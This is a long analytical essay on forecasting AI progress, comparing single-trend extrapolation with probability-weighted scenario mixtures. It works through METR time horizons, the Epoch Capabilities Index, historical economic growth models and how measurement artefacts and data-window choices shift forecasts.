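# Scenario mixtures and single-trend extrapolation in forecasting AI progress

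## The two approaches and the measures they use

Forecasts of AI progress usually start from a record of what earlier systems could do, and most take one of two forms. In single-trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits one curve with fixed parameters to past data and extends it. In a scenario mixture, the forecaster describes several regimes (periods in which progress follows one stable rule, with its own rate and causes), gives each a probability, and adds up their predictions weighted by those probabilities. A mixture needs more parameters and more judgement than a single curve, so a forecaster should have some evidence that the additions improve the forecast.

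Suppose we want to forecast the length of the longest software task that the best AI model will be able to complete half the time at the end of 2027, measured by the working time a skilled human would need. Forecasters usually use data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, as about 12 hours. The end of 2027 is about 22 months after that model's release, or a little over three doublings, so extending the trend gives $12 \times 2^{22/7} \approx 106$ hours, or about two and a half working weeks.

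Suppose the forecaster doubts that one rate will hold throughout. The doubling time might lengthen to 14 months, or growth might be tenfold a year, the pace in the full title of the post *METR Time Horizons*. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Regime from February 2026 | Growth | Weight | Task length at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | doubles every 14 months | 20% | 36 hours |
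| Old trend | doubles every 7 months | 50% | 106 hours |
| Fast growth | tenfold each year | 30% | 817 hours |

The median of this mixture is still 106 hours, the same as the central estimate from the single trend. The mixture's mean is about 305 hours, and four fifths of that comes from the fast regime. The mixture gives a 30% chance that AI could carry out a four-month project unaided, while the single trend predicts that it could not.

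None of these figures is precise to its last digit. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and extending the same seven-month line from those two ends gives 47 and 583 hours. Uncertainty about this one measurement therefore produces a twelvefold range, compared with a 23-fold range between the slowest regime and the fastest. Starting the line instead from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier and managed about five hours, gives a little under 60 hours.

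### Trends, regimes and breaks

The definitions are easier to state on a logarithmic scale. Let $M(t)$ be the measure at time $t$ and let $y(t)=\log_2 M(t)$, so that $y$ increases by 1 each time $M$ doubles. If $M$ grows exponentially, the graph of $y$ against time is a straight line.

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | $y(t)=a+bt$ | One level $a$ and one rate $b$; the doubling time is $1/b$ |
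| Regime | $y(t)=a_k+b_kt$ for $t_k\le t<t_{k+1}$ | Period $k$ has its own level and rate |
| Break | $(a_k,b_k)\ne(a_{k+1},b_{k+1})$ at $t=\tau$ | The date $\tau$ at which level, slope or both change |
| Level shift | $y(t)=a+bt+d$ for $t\ge\tau$ | A one-off jump of $d$ doublings, after which the old rate resumes |
| Slope change | $y(t)=a+bt+c(t-\tau)$ for $t\ge\tau$ | A lasting change of $c$ in the rate |

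A forecaster needs to know the causes of a regime to judge how long it will last, and the regime's formula leaves them out. A single trend need not be a straight line on this scale. Under superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter and the line bends upward, but it is still a single trend if one formula with fixed parameters covers the whole period.

A mixture over regimes is $p(y)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)$, where $p_k$ is the forecast under regime $k$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. Single-trend extrapolation is the special case where one regime has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. A forecaster who extrapolates a single trend therefore assigns zero probability to every other regime.

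### What forecasters extrapolate

Some measures track what goes into AI systems. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies divide that capacity between training, experiments and serving users, so the figure is only indirect evidence of growth in training compute.

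Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer who doubles training compute over a year raises effective compute about twelvefold.

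Inputs are fairly easy to count, but most people want to forecast what AI can do. The obvious measure is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model gets right. Scores make poor long-run trends because they cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%. Near either end of that range, models of different ability get similar scores, and models now move quickly through the middle, where scores distinguish them better. A benchmark that flattens at 97% may look like a plateau in AI when the test just has little room left to show improvement.

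Ho and colleagues get around this by joining about 40 benchmarks together. Their statistical model gives each AI model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, so that

$$\text{score}=S\big(\text{slope}\times(\text{capability}-\text{difficulty})\big),$$

where $S$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. (Chess ratings work in much the same way, and can compare two players who have never met.) The overlap between tests lets the researchers place around 200 models on one scale, including pairs that never took the same benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the public version, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI. Anthropic has an internal counterpart, the AECI, which also covers unreleased models.

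An ECI trend is a number of points per year. It needs no logarithm, and the ratio of two ECI scores has no meaning. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record ECI of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. A single score above the trend line could be a level shift, the start of a slope change, or luck.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon used in the opening question, which is easy to misread. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the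 human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Doing a thousand one-hour problems in a row doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work. Task lengths are based on how long the work would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be quicker.

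The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

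The task suite is also running out of hard tasks. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which is why the example above started from a February model. The current suite therefore can't verify even the low answer to the question about 2027, which is 36 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

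### One history, two models

Economists had already faced the choice between one curve and several regimes, using a much longer data series. World output has grown much faster since the Industrial Revolution than in any earlier period. According to Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth*, this could come from continuous acceleration or from a new growth mode, and if it was a new mode, another might follow.

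The economist Robin Hanson worked out the second reading in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). Hanson modelled 54 estimates of world output, going back two million years, as a sum of exponentials. Nobody has to choose the dates of the regimes in such a model, because a fast-growing term starts out negligible, grows at its own constant rate, and eventually exceeds the others. Hanson's preferred version combines terms as $(x^a+y^a)^{1/a}$, where a large $a$ makes the transition sharp and an $a$ near zero makes it very gradual. The fit gives three modes, in which output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. The transition to farming was sharp, while the transition to industry was slow.

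The three-exponential model fits well, with an average error of 1.7%. The best simple hyperbola, a single curve whose growth rate keeps rising, has an error of 10% and goes to infinity in 2004. But the comparison favors the three-exponential model because it has eight free parameters, including two for the transitions between exponentials, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. There are only 54 data points, and many of them are rough guesses about prehistory.

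Held-out prediction, which tests a model on data not used to fit it, is a fairer comparison. Using only data up to 1900, a version with four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the true figure of 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold. It got the new doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but dated the transition to industry to around 2060, while the full data put it at 2020. Hanson concluded that timing estimates were less reliable than growth rates, which is a problem for forecasting the date of a break.

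David Roodman took the other reading in 2020, in an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Roodman's model has one rule for the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 2019: the larger the economy, the faster it tends to grow, with random shocks on top. Without the shocks, output follows

$$Y(t)\propto (T-t)^{-k},$$

which reaches infinity at the finite date $T$. The reason is that shrinking doubling times can have a finite sum. If a quantity takes seven months to double and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. Roodman's median estimate for $T$ was 2047, give or take 16 years.

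Because the model includes the shocks, Roodman could check how unusual each real observation was. Over the whole period, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The model did worse when it was fitted only to earlier data and tested on the next observation. Fitted to data up to 1700, it put the real output of 1820 at the 95th percentile. The 1870 and 1913 observations were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier growth. Four consecutive observations after 1990 fell at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would scatter evenly, and Roodman took the run of high ones as a strong sign that the 19th century broke with the past. Hanson's version with four exponentials has transitions between growth modes on either side of that century, in 1730 and 1903, with the doubling time of the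 dominant mode falling from 860 years to 58 and then to 15.

Both models fit the same history fairly well but disagree about what comes next. On Roodman's curve, growth should already be speeding up, and each tenfold cut in the time left before 2047 multiplies output about sixtyfold. Hanson's model allows decades of ordinary growth before a sudden shift to a much faster mode. If that mode outpaces the industrial mode by as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors, output would double every one to three weeks. The abstract of another version of Hanson's paper gives a doubling time of days, which suggests how little precision three past transitions can support. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode adds less than 0.4% to the growth rate in 2040 and 6% in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

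Recent data count against both approaches. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, whereas Hanson started from a doubling time of 15 years and expected it to shorten.

An earlier curve of Roodman's type did even worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated world population to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke and which has now passed. Population growth had peaked in 1968. Roodman thinks such infinities mark the point where a model stops being accurate because some neglected factor takes over. If he is right, even the best single accelerating curve implies a later break in the trend, but it doesn't show what will follow.

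### Continuous and discontinuous takeoff

The same ambiguity affects a long-running argument about AI takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly today's kind to AI far beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that takeoff would be discontinuous. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects it to be continuous, and the two later made a bet related to the question. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that people often confuse "discontinuous" with "fast". In its terms, progress is discontinuous only if it switches to a new growth mode, which appears as a jump in capability or in its rate of change. Progress can be fast without such a switch if a single growth mode, such as hyperbolic growth, is steep enough.

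Part of the disagreement is about which reference curve to use. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance well above the extrapolation of past progress, and measures its size in years of progress at the old rate ($d/b$ in the notation above). By that measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. The result depends on how past progress is extrapolated, and AI Impacts says it uses judgement to decide this. A rise far above an exponential can lie exactly on a hyperbola, so whether the Industrial Revolution counts as a discontinuity depends on which of the two curves the observer chose beforehand.

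Yudkowsky and Christiano would still disagree on some points even if they agreed on terms. Yudkowsky argued that once AI does the work of improving AI, returns will either dwindle or explode. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely. His view implies a threshold, like the critical mass in a nuclear reaction, and in the terms used here it is a slope change. Christiano replies that AI that speeds up research a little will come before AI that speeds it up a great deal, so the rate will climb steadily without a threshold. According to the essay, the two sides roughly agree that progress will be very fast once AI matches humans in all areas, but they disagree about the years before that.

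If the research is equally difficult on both paths, the continuous path reaches human-level AI earlier because the acceleration starts sooner. The acceleration should also show up in uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up the people who use them, well before AI can replace a researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. This fits Christiano's view, which predicts a partial speed-up before full automation. It counts against the idea that AI contributes almost nothing until it reaches a threshold, though there could still be a threshold further along.

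## Choose a measure whose trend means something

To say that AI is improving twice as fast as before, we need a scale that lets us compare the two rates. If the scale is uneven, steady progress can look like a break in the trend.

Benchmark scores, which bunch together near 0% and 100%, are the simplest case. Under the ECI's S-shaped curve, a small gain in capability moves a score only about a ninth as far at 97% as at 50%, so scores seem to speed up and then level off even when capability improves steadily. The ECI and the time horizon partly avoid this problem, but their scales may also be uneven in places, which is harder to see.

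### A flat stretch in the time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. In the version that Nguyen and Fithian take as their baseline, the chance $p_j(t)$ that AI $j$ succeeds on a task of human length $t$ follows

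$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta\log_2 t,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the AI's ability and $\beta$ is how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which the right-hand side is zero.

Their first model replaces $\log_2 t$ with $f(\log_2 t)$, where $f$ is a smooth curve that can level off or steepen but never falls. All 26 AIs share the same $f$, which converts human time to difficulty. (METR had tried a separate curve for each AI, which did no better than the straight line.) Their second model also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and lets related tasks share part of that difference. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. If runs were independent, the baseline would imply unanimous results for about 60% of AI-task pairs, but the actual figure is 83%.

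To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each model on four groups and predicted the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both new models beat the baseline on all 12. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the new curves nearly match the old one.

The fitted $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The consequence for growth rates is

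$$\text{doublings of the horizon per year}=\frac{\text{gain in ability per year}}{\text{steepness of }f}.$$

Suppose $f$ is a quarter as steep in the flat stretch as elsewhere. Steady gains in ability would then make the horizon double four times as fast between 2 and 30 minutes, then return to its earlier rate of growth. A forecaster might see two breaks in the trend even though nothing about AI progress had changed.

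This problem mostly doesn't affect METR's published chart, apparently by luck. The abilities $\alpha_j$ from Nguyen and Fithian's second model, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost exactly ($R^2=0.996$), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. Because METR's straight line leaves out the flat stretch, the chart tracks ability, though its labels in minutes are misleading around the middle. The flat stretch is therefore a poor explanation for any acceleration on METR's chart, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. But they see no reason to expect the straight part of $f$ to continue for longer tasks, and they warn that checks on a straight-line model would not detect a new flat or steep stretch.

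### Capability has no natural unit

Even with a perfect conversion table, nobody would know what one unit of general capability is. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, so we can say that a room warmed faster in the morning than in the afternoon. With AI, we can usually say which of two models is better, but we have no agreed way to say how much better. If a measure is reliable only for ranking models, we can stretch its axis in any way that preserves the ranking and describe the data equally well. Stretching can turn a straight line into an exponential, or the reverse. The ECI has risen in fairly straight lines while the time horizon has grown exponentially, and both trends can describe the same progress because the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the ECI.

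Treating the time horizon itself as an amount of capability gives odd results. The step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this, but people choose them mainly because they make the trend line straight. The exponential growth may simply result from measuring in human hours. People's working time seems to multiply with each step in difficulty, so a steady rise in the share of tasks an AI can solve becomes exponential growth in its time horizon. On METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about six percentage points more of the tasks.

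The ECI has a similar problem, because the distances between models on it depend on the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the benchmark scores determine little more than a ranking of the models.

Some conclusions about breaks do survive. If we stretch an axis with a smooth increasing function $g$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(y)=g'(y)\,\frac{dy}{dt}.$$

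Rescaling a measure $y$ to $g(y)$ multiplies its slope by $g'(y)$. When the slope suddenly doubles, $g'(y)$ is the same just before and just after the break, so the slope also doubles on every smooth scale. But the right choice of $g$ can turn gradual acceleration into a straight line. A sharp kink is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a slow bend, as long as the scale itself has no kink at that value of $y$.

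Both popular scales, METR's and the ECI, may have an artefact that makes progress appear to speed up. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single short actions, while most of the rest are longer projects from a separate collection. Longer tasks separate AIs more sharply, because small gains in reliability add up over many steps. If an AI's reliability improves from 99% to 99.5% per step, its results on one-step tasks hardly change, but its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 61%. The share of METR's tasks that AIs solve begins to rise faster at about the point where they finish the short ones. The ECI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and they separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If both scales started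 to reward multi-step reasoning just as developers started to train for it, the same artefact could explain both breaks, and their agreement would be only weak evidence that progress sped up.

There is some evidence against a pure artefact. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the ECI by company in a late-2026 comment on the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. A kink at one point on the scale should bend each company's line when its scores reach that point, so companies with similar scores would be unlikely to show breaks a year apart. A scale that favours reasoning could still exaggerate both breaks, because each company's scores would get an extra boost when it improved its reasoning training. In that case the models did change, but the size of the change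 is uncertain.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons from a separate machine-learning benchmark and finds that a single curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026, a period that includes the 2024 break. This is only weak evidence that the break is absent, because language models estimated how long the tasks take humans and there were no real measurements to check the estimates against.

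### METR's longer tasks

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues addressed the shortage of hard tasks by adding some that they estimate would take people far longer than any in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

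These figures raise the earlier estimate for the end of 2027. Growth from 40 hours in November 2026 with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 490 hours, compared with 106 hours from the older line. A seven-month doubling time from the same starting point gives about 145 hours, so most of the difference comes from the growth rate.

A doubling time of 3.6 months does not establish a new acceleration. News reports give four months for the previous chart, a figure that must refer to recent models because the average since 2019 was seven. The difference between 4 and 3.6 is small, and the tasks have changed. When METR enlarged its task suite by 34% in an earlier revision, it attributed the resulting changes in horizons mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise (METR, 2026). Tasks that take a working week are also longer than the roughly 30 hours covered by Nguyen and Fithian's data,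 so the shape of $f$ at that length is unknown.

The open-ended tasks gave weaker results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers graded the designs. They judged none of them useful, but the models had improved. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

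One reason for the difference is that developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking also makes a task convenient for a benchmark. The tasks that are easiest to measure are therefore often the easiest to train on, and a trend based on them will probably overstate progress on other work.

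The blogger shash42 goes further in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), arguing that the steady doubling is close to a tautology. According to shash42, each extra task solved will continue the line because METR fits an S-shaped curve, adds models that it expects to advance the frontier, and uses the kind of task that developers are trying to improve on. This is half right, since the fitted curve does turn extra tasks solved into multiples of the horizon, but it doesn't determine how often AIs solve extra tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to fit the horizons, so the regular growth over time is a finding about AI. The choice of tasks is the more serious problem, because it affects which kind of AI progress the finding is about.

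*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR's results support the claim of a gap, but it is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because that requires a common unit for both kinds of work. For example, an AI's time horizon on verifiable tasks could go from a day to a week while its test designs go from clearly inadequate to borderline, and nobody could say which improvement was larger.

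### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

The obvious remedy is to measure real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success that forecasters have extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolated frontier on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

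One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the ECI may not be the right measure to extrapolate from. This matters because the larger number in each ratio is a conversion, not a METR measurement, but the conversion would have to be wrong by about five doublings to account for a 33-fold gap. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. That could explain part of the comparison with the frontier, but not the 33-fold ratio, which compares horizons for the same models.

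The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Suppose that 15% of the jobs staff give to an AI are impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, the AI must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If its 80% horizon on possible jobs is a fifth of its 50% horizon, METR's S-shaped curve implies that its 94% horizon is a fifth of its 80% horizon. The impossible jobs would therefore shorten the measured 80% horizon fivefold, even though the AI's ability hadn't changed. If more than 20% of jobs were impossible, the AI couldn't reach 80% success, so it would have no 80% horizon.

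The length of a job also depends on whose working time is used to measure it. METR once gave tasks from its own codebase to both its engineers and outside contractors, and the engineers were about ten times as fast. METR's horizons use a newcomer's time. If the internal figures use an experienced employee's time, they will be much shorter for the same work. Together, a tenfold difference from this and a fivefold one from impossible jobs would more than account for the 33-fold gap, though one or both may be smaller.

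Some of the gap is surely real. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. So Naam is right that a 27-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean staff can hand over 27-hour jobs.

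This doesn't settle how fast AI is improving, since METR found similar exponential trends in other domains at very different levels. Naam's claim about slow growth matters more for a forecast, but it covers only four months. Staff may also give AI harder jobs as it improves, so its success rate on jobs of a given length could stay flat even as it gets better. OpenAI could test this by running every new model on a fixed set of past jobs.

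### What a curve leaves out

A better choice of tasks would still leave two limits. The first is that when every AI fails a task, the data show that it is too hard for the best of them, but not by how much. In Nguyen and Fithian's second model, the estimated difficulty of such a task depends heavily on its human length, so the estimate partly assumes what a forecaster would want to find out. Some important work, such as solving an open research problem, has no known human length. The time horizon could keep doubling for years without showing whether AI was getting closer to solving such a problem.

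The other limit is that a given time horizon need not correspond to any particular effect in the world. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Many uses also require much better than 50% reliability, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to broken ones. In METR's trials, AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower at first and, with many caveats, perhaps 20% faster in later work. The longest horizons rose from about one hour to about five over that time, but that trend alone could not have predicted the change in developers' speed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If so, forecasting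 the date of an economic event requires a second model that connects capability to that event, with its own error bars.

### Checks on a measure

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions to ask about any measure that expresses AI ability in an outside unit such as human time. In their own analysis, they test only the last two and assume favourable answers to the first three.

| Question | A way to check |
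|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent the work we care about? | Have experts judge a sample of real jobs, and compare with the automatic scores |
| Can one ability number per AI explain the results? | Add a second number and see whether held-out predictions improve |
| Does the unit mean the same thing on every task? | Have different groups of people do the same tasks |
| Does the unit predict success? | Plot success against it for each AI |
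| Do equal steps mean the same everywhere? | Fit a flexible curve and look for flat or steep stretches |

Some measures fail these checks. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, so a time horizon for them would mean little. The third question matters even for software. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises METR's horizons by 28 to 47%.

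A forecaster should also check how close the best models are to the maximum score, and stop using a measure for trends once they solve nearly everything. When a new suite replaces an old one, the same models should be tested on both, because otherwise a shift in the level of scores may come from the new tasks rather than the models. This isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for its earlier revision, partly because some were no longer available.

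If a forecast depends on a break in the trend, redrawing the trend without the newest benchmarks, then without the shortest tasks, and then separately for each company is useful. A break that disappears in one of these versions may still be real, but it shouldn't get much weight until someone explains why it disappears.

Outsiders should also be able to repeat the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is weak on this point because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

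## Fit one trend and give it realistic error bars

To fit a trend, a forecaster has to decide which models to include, how to transform their scores, what curve to fit and how far to extend it. These decisions can change the forecast by more than its error bars indicate.

### From a list of models to a line

Forecasters of the frontier usually include only models that set a record when they were released. Companies also release small, cheap models, so a trend fitted to every release would partly reflect their product line-ups. For example, OpenAI's o3 reached a time horizon of 121 minutes in April 2025. Claude Opus 4 reached only 101 minutes a month later, so it is excluded. Four of the 2025 models in the comparison table of METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of its measurements, set a record.

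| Model | Release date | Time horizon | $y=\log_2(\text{minutes})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 minutes | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 minutes | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 minutes | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 minutes | 8.32 |

The last column gives the horizons on the logarithmic scale. Ordinary least squares fits the line $y=a+bt$ that has the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope $b$ is 0.0083 doublings a day, so the doubling time $1/b$ is 120 days, or about four months. The models typically lie a third of a doubling from the line, which is a factor of about 1.26 in the horizon.

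Four points are compatible with many lines, even when the fit looks this tight. The standard 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 66 to 687 days, so these data alone can't rule out the old seven-month rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al.) similarly reports little confidence in its own trend for 2024 and 2025, because that trend used only seven models.

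Some data choices are easy to get wrong. METR doesn't measure every notable model, and in May 2026 its list of recent models without a horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If a missing model would have set a record, the fitted frontier is too low at that date. Release dates are also a little arbitrary. Kwa and colleagues use the day a company first publicly announced a model, which may be long after the model was working. They could no longer test the original GPT-3, so they tested a later substitute and gave it GPT-3's date.

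Because of METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of what coding agents do to the software business, leaves out every model above that limit. If two models come out in the same week, one measured at 15 hours and the other at 20, this rule keeps only the worse one, which flattens the trend line. It would be safer to end the data on the day the first model passes the limit.

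The curve is usually an exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola or a straight line in hours. METR doesn't use a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. Tiny differences in the data can change a logistic curve's estimated ceiling enormously when only the early part of the curve is available.

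### How far the data window moves the forecast

Suppose we start from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours in November 2025, and want the horizon thirteen months later, at the end of 2026:

$$5\times 2^{13/7}\approx 18\text{ hours},\qquad 5\times 2^{13/4}\approx 48\text{ hours}.$$

The two rates come from different stretches of the same history. METR's own fits spread even further.

| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast for December 2026 | Range from METR's interval for the rate |
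|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 17 to 27 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 40 hours | 27 to 65 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 108 hours | none given |

The interval in the first row comes from the previous version of the task suite, which gave almost the same doubling time. Starting the data in 2024 instead of 2019 multiplies the forecast by more than five, while the scatter of a third of a doubling changes it by about a quarter. So a forecaster who reports only the range of 17 to 27 hours leaves out the most important source of uncertainty, the choice of starting year.

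The starting value is uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of 4.3. But most of this error is shared between models, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. It therefore matters less for predicting METR's next measurement on the same tasks than for predicting what AI will be able to do. Even for the latter, the gap between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time becomes the larger source of uncertainty after about 20 months.

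The longest window gives the most data and the narrowest interval, and it is the right choice if the rate has stayed the same. If the rate changed in 2024, the older data still narrow the interval but pull the estimate away from the current rate.

### The same exercise with the ECI

Epoch AI fits a straight line to the ECI scores of the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 and finds a rise of 14 points a year. The first of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024. Twenty-six months at that rate gives

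$$136.6+14\times\tfrac{26}{12}\approx 167$$

for November 2026, while Claude Fable 5.2 recorded 174. The gap of seven points is worth six months of progress at the old rate. Starting from the fitted line instead of o1-mini's own score raises the forecast to 168. The window again matters far more: at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI fits to earlier, non-reasoning models, the forecast would have been about 150.

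The 174 and the line come from different releases of the index, so comparing them does not show that progress has sped up again. Epoch AI estimates all scores jointly, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. In June, the news site ProPakistani (2026) reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the 1 September data, the same models score 162.5 and 161.7. That increase equals about six weeks of progress.

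Such drift is largest at the frontier because Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. If new data shrank the estimated gap between those two models by 5%, a model at 174 would move to about 175.3, even if its estimated lead over GPT-5 hadn't changed. A forecaster should therefore use a single release both to fit the line and to look up the new score.

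Drift as large as the summer's would explain only part of a seven-point gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, which makes a fluke in Fable 5.2's own results less likely too. Whether 174 is surprising depends on how wide the error bars should have been.

### Why the regression's own band is too narrow

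The confidence band that statistical software draws around a fitted line is the range for the line itself, though people often read it as the range for the next model. For Epoch AI's 13 central scores, the 90% band in November 2026 is about 1.4 points either side. Individual models also scatter around the line, typically by 1.2 points, and including this widens the range to 2.5 points either side, or 165 to 170.

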